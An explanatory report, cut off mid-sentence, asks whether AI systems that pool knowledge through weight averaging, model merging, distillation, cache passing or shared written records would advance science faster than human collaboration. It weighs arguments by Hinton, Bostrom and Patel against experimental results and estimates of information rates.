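# Would AI systems that share knowledge directly advance science faster than human collaboration?

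## The claim and the premises it needs

People pass on what they know through speech, writing and teaching, which all take time. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly. Some researchers conclude that AI systems could pool their knowledge in ways that people cannot, and would therefore do science much faster than human scientists working together.

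The best-known source of the idea is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* describes thousands of identical machines that study different data and average what they learn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, had already pointed out that a copy of an artificial mind starts with everything its predecessors knew. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), imagined a company whose workers are all AI systems that merge their knowledge. Hinton was writing about learning, Bostrom about the routes to greater intelligence and Patel about firms, so each account needs further premises to support the claim that sharing knowledge this way would speed up science.

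### Models, weights and copies

A model is a trained neural network. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next example. What the model learns from the examples is stored in its weights.

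Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training and then put it to use. David Gerhard, who heads the computer science department at the University of Manitoba, said on the university's podcast *What's the Big Idea?* that training a new model takes enormous resources, while getting an answer from a finished one takes fairly little.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies start with the same weights, but one can read papers on superconductors while another looks for errors in a simulation. While the weights stay frozen, the first copy's findings about superconductors exist only in the text it is processing, and they are lost when the session ends unless someone saves the text or trains a model on it. Hinton's identical machines pool what they learn during training. A copy doing research is normally in use rather than in training, so his description doesn't apply to it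 without an extra step.

Data also differs from learned knowledge. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's trained weights can use them to recognise galaxies straight away, but if it receives only telescope images, it first has to train a model on them. Patel makes this distinction when he remarks that General Motors could hire all the engineers it wanted from Tesla and would still lack both Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it.

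AI systems can pass knowledge on in two main ways. They can share it directly, by sending weights, changes to weights or internal activations (the numbers that flow through a network while it runs) from one system to another without putting them into language. Or they can use a shared record of text, code, data and results that other agents read and build on, as scientists do with journals.

### Hinton's argument

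Hinton reached his view through a question about hardware. Ordinary computers keep software separate from the machine so that any machine can run any program, but this requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. A network that learns for itself might not need the separation. It could run on cheap, low-power analog chips, each slightly different, and learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip. Such a chip would need a suitable way to learn. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*, from the same period, Hinton (2022) presented a method that he thought the brain's cortex could implement much more easily than backpropagation, the standard training procedure, which sends error signals backwards through the network.

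The weights learned on one of the cheap chips are useless on any other. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A newer machine can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, and Hinton says that "education is a slow and painful process". Brains have the same limitation. A physicist cannot copy the connections between her neurons into a student's brain, so she has to talk, write, set problems and correct the answers.

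Digital hardware uses more energy, but the same weights run on every machine. As a result, Hinton says, "thousands of identical digital agents can look at thousands of different datasets" and then average their weight changes, so each benefits from data it never saw. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Hinton had used almost the same text for a May 2023 lecture in Cambridge, as recorded in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). That version includes the many copies and the averaging, but not the "thousands" or the comparison with chatbots. He has since raised the figure. In a lecture excerpted on the University of Manitoba podcast in 2026, he said large language models are "millions of times better than us at sharing what they learned", then put the margin at 100 million per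 cent, or a factor of about one million. The podcast's host, the economist Michael Benarroch, recalled that the lecture also compared AI to a thousand students combined, each of whom had learned something different over a year at university.

"Thousands of times" compares how much one model and one person have learned, and "millions of times" compares how well machines and people share, so neither number is a rate of discovery. Hinton also supports his conclusion with an argument unrelated to sharing. Digital machines can use backpropagation, which he thinks scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. If he is right about that, a digital system could acquire knowledge better than a brain even if its copies never exchanged anything.

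Acquiring knowledge that somebody already has is a different task from finding out what nobody knows. If a thousand students pool their lecture notes, they can learn a great deal, but only what was in the lectures. The difference came up when Hinton spoke in Toronto in October 2023. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that professors and students asked, among other questions, whether an AI could come up with the law of gravity if nobody had yet devised it.

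### Collective superintelligence and automated firms

Bostrom gave an older, more general version in 2009, listing several advantages that machines would have over brains: an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, the machine's architecture and learning algorithms may be better, and copying is easy, with each new copy "endowed with all the knowledge accumulated by its predecessors".

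His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, sorts such advantages into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, however much time they have. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as one made up of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

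Human groups already work on this principle. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* treats companies as strong examples of collective intelligence, though Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, notes that a collective is especially good at work that can be split up and done in parallel, and that it improves by gaining members or organising them better. So a collective could meet the definition through size alone, even if its members communicate no better than people do.

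Patel's essay, which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives communication a much larger role. He assumes AI systems that can do basically anything a person can do, and asks what a company of them would look like. It could make as many copies of its best engineer, or of a whole team that had worked well together, as it had the computing power to run. It could also merge what the copies learned. His running example is a central AI modelled on Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, which sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. He suggests this could happen through written summaries, shared internal representations, or direct edits to the weights that encode a particular insight. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

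People, by contrast, spend years or decades learning what their jobs require, because "biological brains don't allow information to be copy-pasted". Patel cites two observations as signs of how much this limits people. Top achievers in many fields are getting older, perhaps because the frontier of knowledge takes longer to reach. Talented people also gain a great deal by crowding into the same cities and firms, where knowledge flows only slightly better. He acknowledges that all this is speculative, and is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

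### More workers, faster workers and better sharing

Patel says that "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer" will speed up innovation in AI firms. These are separate advantages, and a population of AI systems might also out-research a human one because each system thinks faster. This report covers only the advantage of sharing knowledge better.

Suppose a laboratory replaces 10 scientists with 1,000 copies of a model, each as able as a scientist and 10 times as fast, giving it 1,000 times as much research labour. If discoveries rise in proportion to labour, which is a generous assumption, the extra workers and their speed would fully account for a 1,000-fold increase in discoveries. If discoveries instead increased 3,000-fold, sharing could account for the remaining factor of 3.

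A fair test therefore holds the number of workers, their speed and their ability fixed and varies only the sharing. The collective gain is what a group achieves beyond the same workers with the same resources working apart. As a ratio:

G = D(sharing) / D(apart)

D stands for the discoveries a group makes in a given time. In a matched comparison, both groups have the same number of agents and the same total computation. That total includes the computation used for sharing, since an agent that is reading reports or merging weights is not running experiments. If G is above 1, sharing helps.

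That still does not make AI systems better collaborators than people, because human groups also have a collective gain. Scientists who read one another's papers get further than those who do not. The claim is that G is substantially larger for AI systems that share directly than for people who talk, write and teach. An experiment can also test the channel by itself by giving two groups of identical AI agents the same work and letting one group exchange text while the other exchanges weights.

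Copying is hard to classify because it both adds a worker and transfers knowledge. A new copy arrives fully trained, without the decades of education a human recruit needs. In a matched comparison, both groups begin with identical copies, so this head start cancels out and the result depends only on what the copies learn after they start on different work. In a comparison with people, the head start counts as a benefit of sharing, because the copy acquires an older system's knowledge in the time it takes to copy a file.

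### Five premises

With numbers and speed set aside, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems pass on learned knowledge faster, and with less loss, than people do.
2. Slow communication holds human science back substantially.
3. A group that shares still explores different ideas.
4. No other bottleneck cancels the gain.
5. The owners of the systems let them share.

The full claim requires all five premises. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. Most of them can also be partly true, which would leave a smaller gain instead of none.

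For the premise about passing on knowledge, transfer time has to include everything up to the point where the receiver can use what the sender knew. If a file arrives in a second but the receiver needs a week of training to benefit from it, the transfer takes about a week. Hinton has also given figures in bits, but the number of bits in a file doesn't show how long this takes. "Less loss" has to mean that the receiver afterwards does the task about as well as the sender, without getting worse at what it could do before. This also has to hold for the kind of knowledge that research produces, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running or the memory of a method that failed. Patel assumes this when he writes that every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies will survive intact.

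The premise about human science is that today's scientists, with their present talent, instruments and budgets, would increase their output by a large factor if each knew at once whatever useful thing a colleague had learned. The gain could come from saving time on teaching, reading and meetings, from avoiding duplicated work, or from combining related findings now known only to people who never meet. Slow communication alone doesn't make the premise true. In a field where each experiment takes five years, sending results by letter would do little harm. Human collaboration also improves over time. Bostrom counts the scientific journal, peer review and better tools for collaboration among the ways to raise people's collective intelligence.

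Averaging makes copies alike, and this loss of variety matters. At the Toronto event, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel wondered whether a more intelligent AI might still find people interesting. She said she didn't have to be smarter to be worth talking to: "I just have to have some knowledge that you don't have", or a different way of looking at the problem. Two copies that have just merged everything have neither to offer each other. They are also likely to get the same questions wrong, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. Benarroch thought that his best papers came from disagreements with his co-author. Patel likes the idea that a large company could run as the product of a single mind, which may suit a company better than a research field. He also mentions in a note that AI systems might do well to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress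 a thought can turn information into insight. For the premise to hold, agents that share knowledge must keep trying different approaches, and they must gain more from the shared knowledge than they lose from reduced variety.

A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of research however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with eight spent waiting for cells to grow and four on reading, discussion and writing. If perfect sharing cut the four months to nothing, the project would still take eight, so it would be only 1.5 times as fast. Better sharing could also shorten the eight months by making it unnecessary to repeat experiments that another agent has already run. The premise requires only that bottlenecks leave most of the gain in place. Bostrom's remark that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization"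 gives the premise some support. But other remarks by the same people point to limits outside the mind. Hinton told his Toronto audience that neural networks could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world. Patel accepts, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which in a market comes from profits and losses. In science that measure comes mostly from experiments, which take computation, materials and time.

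Read narrowly, the premise about owners applies within a single company, which can pool what a million copies of its own model learn whenever it chooses. Read broadly, it applies to science as a whole, and competing companies, universities and states would have to open their models, or at least their results, to each other. Patel expects pressure against such openness. He argues that once a firm can copy labour at will, its remaining advantage is its intellectual property, meaning the models and data that others lack. The same change that makes sharing easier inside a firm therefore gives it a reason to share less with outsiders. Owners and researchers also have reasons other than money to limit sharing. Gerhard wants universities to build their own models, partly so that researchers can use them without worrying about where their data goes, and he notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos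 model from the public because of what it could do to other people's software.

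## How one AI system passes on what it has learned

Hinton's identical machines average their weight changes while they train. AI systems have several other ways to pass on what they have learned, and some work between models that share only the ability to read text. The methods differ in what one system sends, how similar the two systems must be, and how much the receiver can use.

### Averaging gradients during training

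Suppose K copies of a model start with the same weights, w, and each gets a different batch of examples. Copy k computes its gradient, g_k, which is a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the rate at which the copy's error would rise if that weight increased slightly, so changing the weights in the opposite direction reduces the error. The copies then exchange gradients, average them and all make the same adjustment:

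w ← w − η·(1/K)·Σ g_k

Here Σ g_k is the sum of the K gradients, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. Every copy now has the same weights again and moves on to its next batch.

If the batches are the same size, this exchange loses nothing, because the average gradient is the one a single copy would have computed from all K batches together. The copies must have the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's units and layers) and the same weights at every step, so they never learn different things. They are one model, run on many machines to get through its training data sooner. After a point, adding machines helps less and less.

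They also need very fast connections, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. At two bytes per number, the gradient for a model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 160 seconds, and training takes many thousands of steps. Developers therefore usually train on processors that are close together and share special high-speed links, as *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) explains.

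### Averaging weights after separate training

Copies of a model can also train separately and then average their weights. Federated averaging works this way, and organisations can use it to train a model together without exchanging their data. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, applies a similar idea to training language models on processors that are far apart.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the procedure. Each copy starts from the shared weights and trains alone for H steps. The program then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses the result to update the shared weights. It usually adds momentum, meaning that each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. All the copies start the next round from the new shared weights.

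If H is 500, the copies communicate once for every 500 times in ordinary training. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), earlier experiments had cut communication by up to that factor, with models of up to 10 billion weights. With up to eight copies, models trained with DiLoCo also predicted text as well as ordinarily trained models did. Those experiments mostly measured text prediction, and researchers had looked much less at how well the models do tasks after further tuning. According to *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, a later version that rounds the numbers before sending them, among other changes, needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth for similar quality.

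Averaging the weights of several copies of a model dilutes changes that only some of the copies learned. In a model with only two weights, training on one dataset might change copy A's weights by (+2, 0), while training on another changes copy B's by (0, +2). The average change is (+1, +1), which contains half of what each copy learned. If 1,000 copies had each changed a different weight, the average would keep a thousandth of each change, but it would keep in full any change that all 1,000 had made.

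So the more copies have learned something, the better averaging preserves it. This is a drawback for research, because a discovery usually starts with one copy.

DiLoCo can tolerate the problem because training continues, so in the next round copy A's data still pushes the first weight up and copy B's data still pushes the second. The program can also take a step larger than the average, and a step twice as large would give (+2, +2). But a copy that has finished an experiment and has no more data of that kind can't repeat its push in later rounds.

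### Adding the changes of separately tuned models

Developers often take one general model and tune several versions of it for different jobs, such as mathematics and coding. They can then merge the versions without any further training. The oldest method, task arithmetic, subtracts the original weights W₀ from each tuned model's weights Wᵢ to get that model's change, and adds the changes to the original:

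W = W₀ + α·Σ (Wᵢ − W₀)

The factor α sets how strongly the changes count. With two models, α = 0.5 averages the changes and α = 1 adds them together (*Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). The choice of α affects the two-weight example as follows.

| Change in copy A | Change in copy B | Average (α = 0.5) | Sum (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, 0) | (0, +2) | (+1, +1) | (+2, +2) |
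| (+2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (+2, 0) | (+2, 0) | (+2, 0) | (+4, 0) |

Adding the changes preserves everything both copies learned if they changed different weights. If they changed the same weight in opposite directions, the changes cancel under either method. If they learned the same thing, adding applies the same change twice and overshoots. No single value of α is right for all three cases, and all three will occur between two real models with billions of weights.

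In a real network, the effect of one weight depends on the others, so a change that improved copy A's chemistry may do something different once copy B's changes have altered the layers around it. The sum (+2, +2) preserves both changes exactly, but the merged model may still fail at one or both jobs.

The models also need a common starting point. Two networks trained from different random weights can do the same job with their units in a different order, so the millionth weight in one doesn't correspond to the millionth weight in the other. Researchers have methods for lining up the units first, but most merging combines only models that were further trained from the same original, which avoids the problem.

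How well merging works depends heavily on which descendants are merged. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) examined four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 publicly available tuned versions of each. Different people had made these versions for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. The study merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions and ran the merged models on 16 standard tests. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the original model and the best single version, and the average improvement was generally below 1%. TIES, a more elaborate method that drops small changes and then keeps only those that agree on whether to raise or lower a weight, stayed close to the original model.

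Merging works much better when developers plan for it. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), merging gave an 8-billion-weight model 99.0% of the separate experts' improvement, and a 1.7-billion-weight model 87.3%. Merging also worked better when the experts' fields overlapped less. Computing the merged weights took minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing a good merge required testing on graphics processors.

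*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which six specialist models had gone through several stages of large-scale tuning and drifted far from the model they started from. The best of three merging methods kept less than half of the specialists' improvement. All three made the model slightly worse than the starting model at two of the six kinds of task, general reasoning and business tasks that involve using tools.

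Liang and colleagues think earlier studies were more optimistic because most of them used specialists that had stayed close to the original. If this explanation is right, merging works well for small lessons and poorly for large ones. A copy that had spent a year becoming expert in a new field would have the most to pass on but would be hard to merge.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers or from its probabilities, which also show how likely the teacher was to write other tokens.

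In the offline form, the student trains on answers that the teacher has already written. A weakness appears when the student has to write its own. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for each position in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities, p, towards the teacher's, q. The usual measure of the distance between them is

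D(p‖q) = Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over the possible tokens v. If the student gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20% and the teacher gives each 50%, the distance is about 0.19. It falls to zero when they agree.

Liang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to combine the knowledge of all six specialists in one model. They began with a student model made by averaging the weights of the original model and the specialists. It performed poorly, but its predictions were closer to the specialists', which made it easier to train. For training, they chose questions that a specialist had answered correctly and the original model had not. They added a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to keep the student from losing existing knowledge. A short final round of training covered the fields where the student still lagged.

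| Method | Average score | Share of the specialists' improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Averaging weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Offline distillation from correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Offline distillation from probabilities | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
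| Each specialist in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

The percentages exaggerate the differences, because the specialists were only 3.57 points better than the original model. The results in five of the six fields also rely at least partly on a company's private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. On an openly available model with five specialists, the full method kept 97.5%, slightly more than the 94.1% kept by the best earlier method.

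The main stage of the transfer used 164 updates with 256 new questions each, or about 42,000 questions. The original model's answers to questions like these averaged between 1,100 and 5,500 tokens, depending on the field. The transfer takes little compute compared with training the specialists and is much faster than a degree course, but somebody still has to design and check the training run.

Distillation places fewer constraints on the two models than merging does. A student that learns from finished text can have a completely different architecture from its teacher. Learning from probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. But the student learns only what the training questions bring out. If a specialist model has learned that a certain method fails and no question touches on it, the student probably won't learn this. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher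 On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also warns that developers can't control which older skills the new training overwrites.

Companies already build large models this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes training separate experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then distilling them into one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing the same with twelve experts. Each had 250 billion weights, so the twelve would not fit on the processors together, and the system swapped them in one at a time.

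These models come close to Patel's idea of a central AI that sends out copies and reabsorbs what they have learned. But the developers decided in advance what each specialist should learn, and had questions ready to test whether the student had learned it. They would have no such questions ready for an unexpected result from a research copy.

Transfer between different architectures without any training is much less complete. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, gave AI research agents 141 trained models and asked them to set the weights of a small new model whose dimensions matched none of them. The agents could not use training data or gradient updates. After nearly 12 days, their best method closed 62% of the gap between random weights and a trained model of similar size. It worked largely by compressing the old models' statistics about which token tends to follow which.

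### Passing activations between running models

The methods described so far all change the receiver's weights. Two running models can also share what they are currently processing by sending activations or an attention cache. As a language model reads, each layer stores numbers called keys and values for every token, which the model uses to find and retrieve relevant earlier parts of the text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of such methods, calls this attention cache the KV cache. If one model sends its cache to another, the receiver doesn't have to read the text itself.

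*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested how much information one copy of a model can pass to another through its cache. One copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights read a short passage that contained the answer to a question. A second copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out, then had to answer the question. It was right 18% of the time on its own, 55.5% when it could consult the first copy's cache alongside its own, and 69.5% when a small trained adapter was added. When it read the full passage instead, it was right 66.5% of the time. On 200 questions, the difference between 69.5% and 66.5% could easily be chance, so consulting the cache with the adapter worked about as well as reading the full passage.

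How the receiver used the cache made a large difference. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the receiver's own keys with the most similar ones among 6,000 that the same model had produced for other texts, and accuracy fell to zero. Overwriting activations raised the score from 20% to about 57%, but the researchers told the program which words and layer to overwrite, which an agent at work would have to find out for itself.

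The two models had to be almost identical. When the sender came from another model family, the cache produced at most 8% correct answers, no better than a control in which neither model had seen the answer. The method is therefore best suited to copies of the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) likewise says that copies can share caches directly, while different models generally need a translation step.

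Other researchers have trained such translators, with better results. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports accuracy about 3.1 to 5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text, in less than half the time. But both models must be reading the same text, a serious limit for agents that have been doing different work. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) removed this requirement. In early experiments, the system was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text and improved one standard accuracy score by 7.5%. Its translator took up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for the older one.

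A better score doesn't prove that the message carried the knowledge, because the message also gives the second model extra numbers to compute with, and these alone might help. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing the real message with one produced for a different question, and with one that the second model generates itself using the same amount of computation. Deng and colleagues ran a version of the first comparison, and the trained method that had looked strongest for activations failed it. They also cite a controlled study in which this kind of channel matched text but never beat it.

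These results are modest evidence for Hinton's claim. The clearest gain is speed. The tests involve short facts and standard questions, and none transfers a research skill. The transfer is also temporary, because the receiver's weights stay the same and the borrowed cache disappears with the session unless someone saves it.

### Fixed weights and the word "instantly"

Hinton has sometimes put the claim more strongly. An essay in the Korean outlet OhmyNews quotes him as saying that digital systems "can share what they know instantly", as if 10,000 people all knew whatever one of them had learned. The essay objects that today's chatbots don't learn in real time. Their weights change when the developer prepares a new version. If a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is because the program has saved earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads.

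Another objection in the essay is that one copy's experience may call for raising a weight while another's calls for lowering it, as in the cancelling case of the two-weight example. Ordinary training regularly settles such conflicts by compromise, so this objection is weaker than the one about fixed weights. The essay's further objection, that different machines don't compute exactly the same results, matters little here because small rounding differences don't stop a copied model from working.

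The objection about fixed weights is correct for a copy doing research, whose findings stay in its context (the text it is processing) or its notes. Suppose it discovers that a catalyst stops working above a certain temperature. For every copy to know this without looking it up, someone has to save the result, check it, write training examples, train the model, test it for damage and install the new weights everywhere. Only the last step is fast. The 20 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take 16 seconds to arrive over a ten-gigabit connection.

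Training the model on new facts tends to damage old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The ability to keep learning without it is called continual learning. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026) measured the problem by teaching a 4-billion-weight model 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. After teaching the last fact, they asked the model about the first 19.

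The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when its training repeated each fact in two fixed formats. Training on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, raised this to 46%. Three kinds of distillation scored between 13% and 31%. The original model did better than all of these when it was given the relevant fact in writing, answering 91% correctly, though under more lenient marking.

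How the researchers taught an old fact made no clear difference to whether it survived, but teaching later facts with varied examples did much less damage to the old ones. Even when a model failed every question about an old fact, it often still assigned a higher probability to the sentence stating that fact than it had before training. This suggests that better methods might recover some of the loss. The experiment used small models and taught them one fact at a time, whereas a large company can collect thousands of findings and mix them with older material.

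Researchers disagree about how soon this will change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. O'Neill and colleagues' results from July 2026 show that common training methods had not produced such a solution for small open models. These results are weak evidence of what the largest companies may have achieved privately.

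One attempt at a solution is Nested Learning, a method from Google Research in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Google reported that it did better than several standard designs on tests that included finding details in long texts. But Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said the results did not solve forgetting.

Goodhart also gave a reason to keep weights fixed even if forgetting were solved. Users trust a model because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today", and a model that kept learning might behave differently for different people. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that by the time a model is in wide use, it has test results, safety reviews and perhaps an outside approval. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so any new learning puts them in doubt. A company that merged its copies' discoveries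 every night would have to decide each time how much of this checking to repeat.

An AI system may be able to pass on what it has learned without changes to its weights. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents the case for this but argues against it. The case is that a new employee may need six months to become useful, so a model that could keep six months of experience in its context might not need to retrain. Patel replies that the context can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users, and that people seem to compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. He adds that companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the models.

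Whether AI systems pass on knowledge faster and with less loss than people depends on what "pass on" means. Copying a trained model is fast and complete. Adding one copy's new discovery to the weights of all the others is slow by computer standards and often damages other things they have learned. It may still be faster than teaching the discovery to 10,000 people, who also forget some of what they learn.

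### The shared record

The remaining method is for agents to write down what they find where other agents can read it. They can share text, code, data and results with any agent able to read them, including a different model from a different company. Programs, tables of measurements and the words of a sentence all arrive intact. But whatever the sender didn't write down is missing, such as a hunch about which result looked suspicious. Every reader also has to find the right entry and spend computation on reading it.

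The record has an advantage over weights, especially in science, because another agent can use it to look up who made a claim, read the evidence and repeat the experiment. Merged weights don't list where each piece of knowledge came from. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* notes that nothing in a merged model even shows which field it failed to learn.

Agora, the system in which agents worked on the weight-transfer problem, stores every contribution in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. A contribution can be a result, a hypothesis, an insight or a check of someone else's work, and it links to the earlier contributions it builds on. An agent starts by requesting a summary of the record, which lists the best results, unchecked claims and neglected ideas. It then picks something to build on, runs its experiment and publishes the outcome, even if the experiment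 fails. Zhang and colleagues report that 13 agents made 1,703 contributions. The agents had no manager and no shared conversation. They learned of each other's methods mainly by reading, although eight of them ran on one computer and could see one another's processes.

Research agents currently rely on text to share what they have learned. In a survey of AI agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe groups that divide up roles, discuss problems in ordinary language and use shared memory. Deng and colleagues say that agents in every deployed system of this type communicate only through text, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim. Some systems reuse a cache when the same model has to process the same text again, but this only avoids repeating the computation.

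Developers use merging and distillation to build a model, before any copy of it starts on a research project. A copy's discoveries can reach the weights of a later model if the developer trains that model on the records the agents have left. Until then, an agent has to read about what another has found, as a human scientist does, though it reads much faster.

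## How much is learned from what is sent

Hinton bases his case on how many bits machines and people can send each other. On Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he said that copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange around a trillion bits each time they share. He put a spoken sentence at perhaps a hundred bits, and said people share a few bits a second, or ten if they are lucky. He concluded that machines are billions of times better at sharing.

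Dividing a trillion by a hundred gives an advantage of ten billion. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* records that Hinton repeated the trillion-bit figure on another podcast in 2026, but the University of Bristol's abstract for his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* puts the advantage at only millions. Even by his own figures, a millionfold advantage in sharing comes with only a thousandfold advantage in knowledge. Much of the difference comes from treating bits sent as if they were bits learned.

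### What the human figures count

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer or word with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so it carries fewer bits the more predictable it is, and almost none when it is nearly certain.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, analysed recordings of 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. The speech conveyed about 39 bits of information a second on average. This rate varied less than the speed of speech, because languages spoken at more syllables a second tend to carry less information in each syllable. *Professional or Amateur?* likewise gives 35 to 40 bits a second, at around six syllables a second, and suggests that sign languages convey meaning about as fast with two signs a second.

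The figure of 39 bits a second is probably too high for a listener who follows the whole sentence, because Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of printed English carries about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. Someone speaking 150 words a minute, or about 15 characters a second counting spaces, would then convey about 15 bits a second.

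Zheng and Meister's survey, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found rates of around 10 bits a second for activities as different as typing, movement, perception and memory. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that such a rate counts pressing a different key as information because it changes the text, but doesn't count pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes.

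The human figures therefore count only what affects the result, whereas Hinton's trillion bits is roughly the size of the whole message. A fair comparison would measure both the same way. A standard digital telephone line sends speech at 64,000 bits a second, so a five-second sentence takes up 320,000 bits. If we compare message sizes, the machines' advantage over the sentence falls from a factor of ten billion to about three million. Counting only the information in each message instead reduces the advantage much further.

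### Why a short sentence can be enough

*Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* describes language as a code for changing the listener's mental state. Listeners decode the words into an approximation of what the speaker meant, and they predict upcoming words. How much they learn from a sentence therefore depends on what they already know.

Suppose a group of biologists wants to know why its cells keep dying. It has a list of 16 equally likely causes, each of which would take a month to test. A colleague at another laboratory says, "It's the serum." Choosing one cause out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which a person can convey in 0.4 seconds at 10 bits a second. Those 4 bits could save the group more than a year of work. A passer-by who hears the same sentence learns almost nothing useful, because he doesn't have the list of causes or the skill to act on the answer.

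Background knowledge takes far longer to pass on. A student who absorbed 10 bits a second for eight hours a day, 200 days a year, would take in about 230 million bits (29 megabytes) over a four-year degree, and no student remembers all of it. Hinton's contrast between copying a model and teaching a person is strongest for this kind of knowledge.

Two copies of a model share the same training, much as the biologists and their colleague share the same education, so a short message can give one copy most of what it needs from the other's latest experiment. Exchanging trillions of bits therefore matters much less than it did when the model was being built. Such an exchange also works best between nearly identical copies, which have the least background to transfer.

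### How much information an update contains

The gradients that copies of a model average during training take up far more space than the examples they calculate them from. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model, the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, whose training began with batches of 4 million tokens. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token in a batch needs at most 17 bits, and the whole batch takes up 68 million bits, or 8.5 megabytes. The gradient, at two bytes per weight, takes up 6.5 trillion bits, about 95,000 times as much.

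Those extra bits hold no extra information about the world. Another copy with the same weights could work out the same gradient from the text alone. In general,

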